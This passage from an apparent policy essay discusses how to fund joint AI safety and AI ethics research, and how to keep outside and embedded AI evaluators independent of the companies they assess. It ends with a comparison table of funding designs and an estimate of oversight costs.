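A mixed review panel can protect joint proposals, but only if neither field can outvote the other. Suppose a panel has eight safety reviewers and two ethics reviewers who score proposals out of 10. Safety reviewers give a purely technical proposal 9 and ethics reviewers give it 4, for an average of 8. Both groups give a joint proposal 7, so the technical proposal wins. With the same scores but five reviewers from each field, the technical proposal's average falls to 6.5 and the joint proposal wins.

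A panel split evenly between the two fields will usually pass over a daring proposal that one field loves and the other dislikes in favour of one that everybody finds acceptable, so joint programmes could end up with bland research. One remedy is to let each field's reviewers choose one proposal per round to fund despite the other field's objections. The panel would then have to explain in writing why the other field's reviewers objected.

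Requiring co-authors from both fields is easier to enforce, but it may not bring in many new people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. A programme that demands a co-author from the other field might therefore give most of its money to the few people who already have one, which would support good work but not widen the group. It would also tempt other teams to add a name at the last minute, and unless someone checked, they would be funded for joint work they hadn't done. Small grants for pairs who have never published together would help bring in new people, and a meeting before the deadline could help strangers find each other, as in the Harvard experiment.

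Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on problems where each field has something the other lacks. For example, they cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, and a proof that a model is harder to train when it must be both robust and private. Someone who studies only one safeguard will miss such conflicts. A programme could fund teams to test several safeguards on the same model and record who is worse off under each combination.

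Evaluation is another promising subject. Among the papers in their three rarer engagement modes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found doubts about what AI tests can prove in about three quarters of those from each field. Interest in public oversight was less even, with the topic coming up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields but only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. But seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed it, so a programme on oversight might have to recruit some of the harshest critics.

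To work together, critics and the people they criticize need a way to disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest adversarial workshops, debates and joint red-teaming, in which people from both fields attack a system to find its faults. They also want researchers to separate disputes about facts from conflicts of values. An experiment can settle whether a filter blocks more posts by Black users, but if a team agrees that it does and disagrees about whether reducing instructions for weapons justifies this, more data won't be enough.

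Before making the final payment, a funder could require each half of a joint team to write a page on what the other half believes, which the other half would have to accept as fair. Adversarial collaborations already use such summaries. The team would then list its remaining disagreements and mark each one as factual or moral. This is hard to do without talking to one's partners, so it would expose many projects that are joint in name only. Teams might still invent a disagreement to meet the requirement, but an outside reviewer who interviewed each half separately would be more likely to notice.

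### Evaluators who need a company's permission

Outside evaluators of AI models have the same problem as the academics at Meta, and they also need access repeatedly. METR, for example, depends on developers voluntarily giving it access to unreleased models. Losing access leaves an evaluator with little to do, while a university researcher can study something else.

Suppose a company renews an evaluator's access each year with a 90% chance after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. An evaluator that always writes mild reports can expect an average of ten years of access (1 ÷ 0.1), compared with two and a half (1 ÷ 0.4) for one that always writes harsh reports. Evaluators can notice this incentive without the company threatening anyone. Even if they all ignore it and write what they believe, the harsher ones will lose access sooner, and after a few years most of those left will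 be mild.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a company's systems from within. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding should improve access a great deal, because an evaluator inside the company can follow a model through training, talk to the engineers and hear about tests that went badly, whereas one outside may see only a nearly finished product for a few weeks.

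Embedding could also weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators who share an office with a team for a year will make friends there, and some may want a job. They will also learn secrets, which gives the company a legitimate reason to check what they publish and a chance to remove embarrassing material too. The signed statement *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* asked that month for terms that would make such arrangements credible. The pledges are voluntary, so the companies can still decide whom to admit and when to stop unless they sign contracts that say otherwise.

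There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered most.

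AI companies could copy this by paying into a fund that assigns evaluators for fixed terms. Rechecking results would be harder than it is for a chimney, which has one level of emissions at a time, because two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and some would refuse to work with certain companies. But fixed terms and central payment would remove the incentive to soften reports in the example above, because a harsh report could no longer shorten the evaluator's stay.

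Joint work between the fields also depends on who the evaluators are. A team of only security experts could be completely independent and still never ask whether a model treats some users worse. Embedding one ethics researcher and one safety researcher with the same access would give both of them access that neither field's donors can buy and that both would have reason to defend.

### What each design leaves open

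The table compares the main designs by the six powers, with the choice of participants and the review of proposals in one column.

| Design | Sets the problem | Chooses people and projects | Controls data or models | Can hold back results | If the largest funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Research Committee, after consulting sponsors | Independent committee and board | Mostly not the sponsors | Nobody, since it publishes all findings | It loses about half its revenue and its balance |
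| Meta election study | Academics, within the data Meta had | Meta chose two leaders, who chose the rest | Meta | Meta, on privacy or legal grounds | No further study |
| AI Safety Fund | The companies' forum | The forum, since 2025 | Companies, for closed models | Depends on grant terms | Depends on the other donors |
| Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute | Partly companies | Depends on grant terms | It probably ends if the government leaves |
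| BRAID | Research council, then the Edinburgh team | Edinburgh team and reviewers | Depends on the project | Depends on partners | It ends |
| DAIR | Researchers and communities | DAIR | Companies, for closed systems | DAIR | It has to replace a foundation |
| Embedded evaluators | Company and evaluator, by agreement | The company has to admit them | The company | Depends on the contract | Access ends |

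HEI comes closest to neutrality on results, but its sponsors still have a say in its general plan, and one of them provides half its money. The AI funds and BRAID are more exposed to funder influence over topics, because the funder or its close partner writes the call for proposals. DAIR avoids company control but has limited access, while embedded evaluators get more access at the risk of being controlled by the company.

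None of the seven addresses bridging in name only. A firewall might make it harder to stop, because a donor who notices it has no right to intervene. Somebody independent of the donors has to check for it, and that costs money. In the year to June 2024, HEI spent $5.2 million on its core research studies and another $1.9 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, or 36 cents for every dollar of research. At the same ratio, a $10 million fund for joint work would spend about $2.7 million on these tasks, which is a lot to ask of donors who want their money to go to research.
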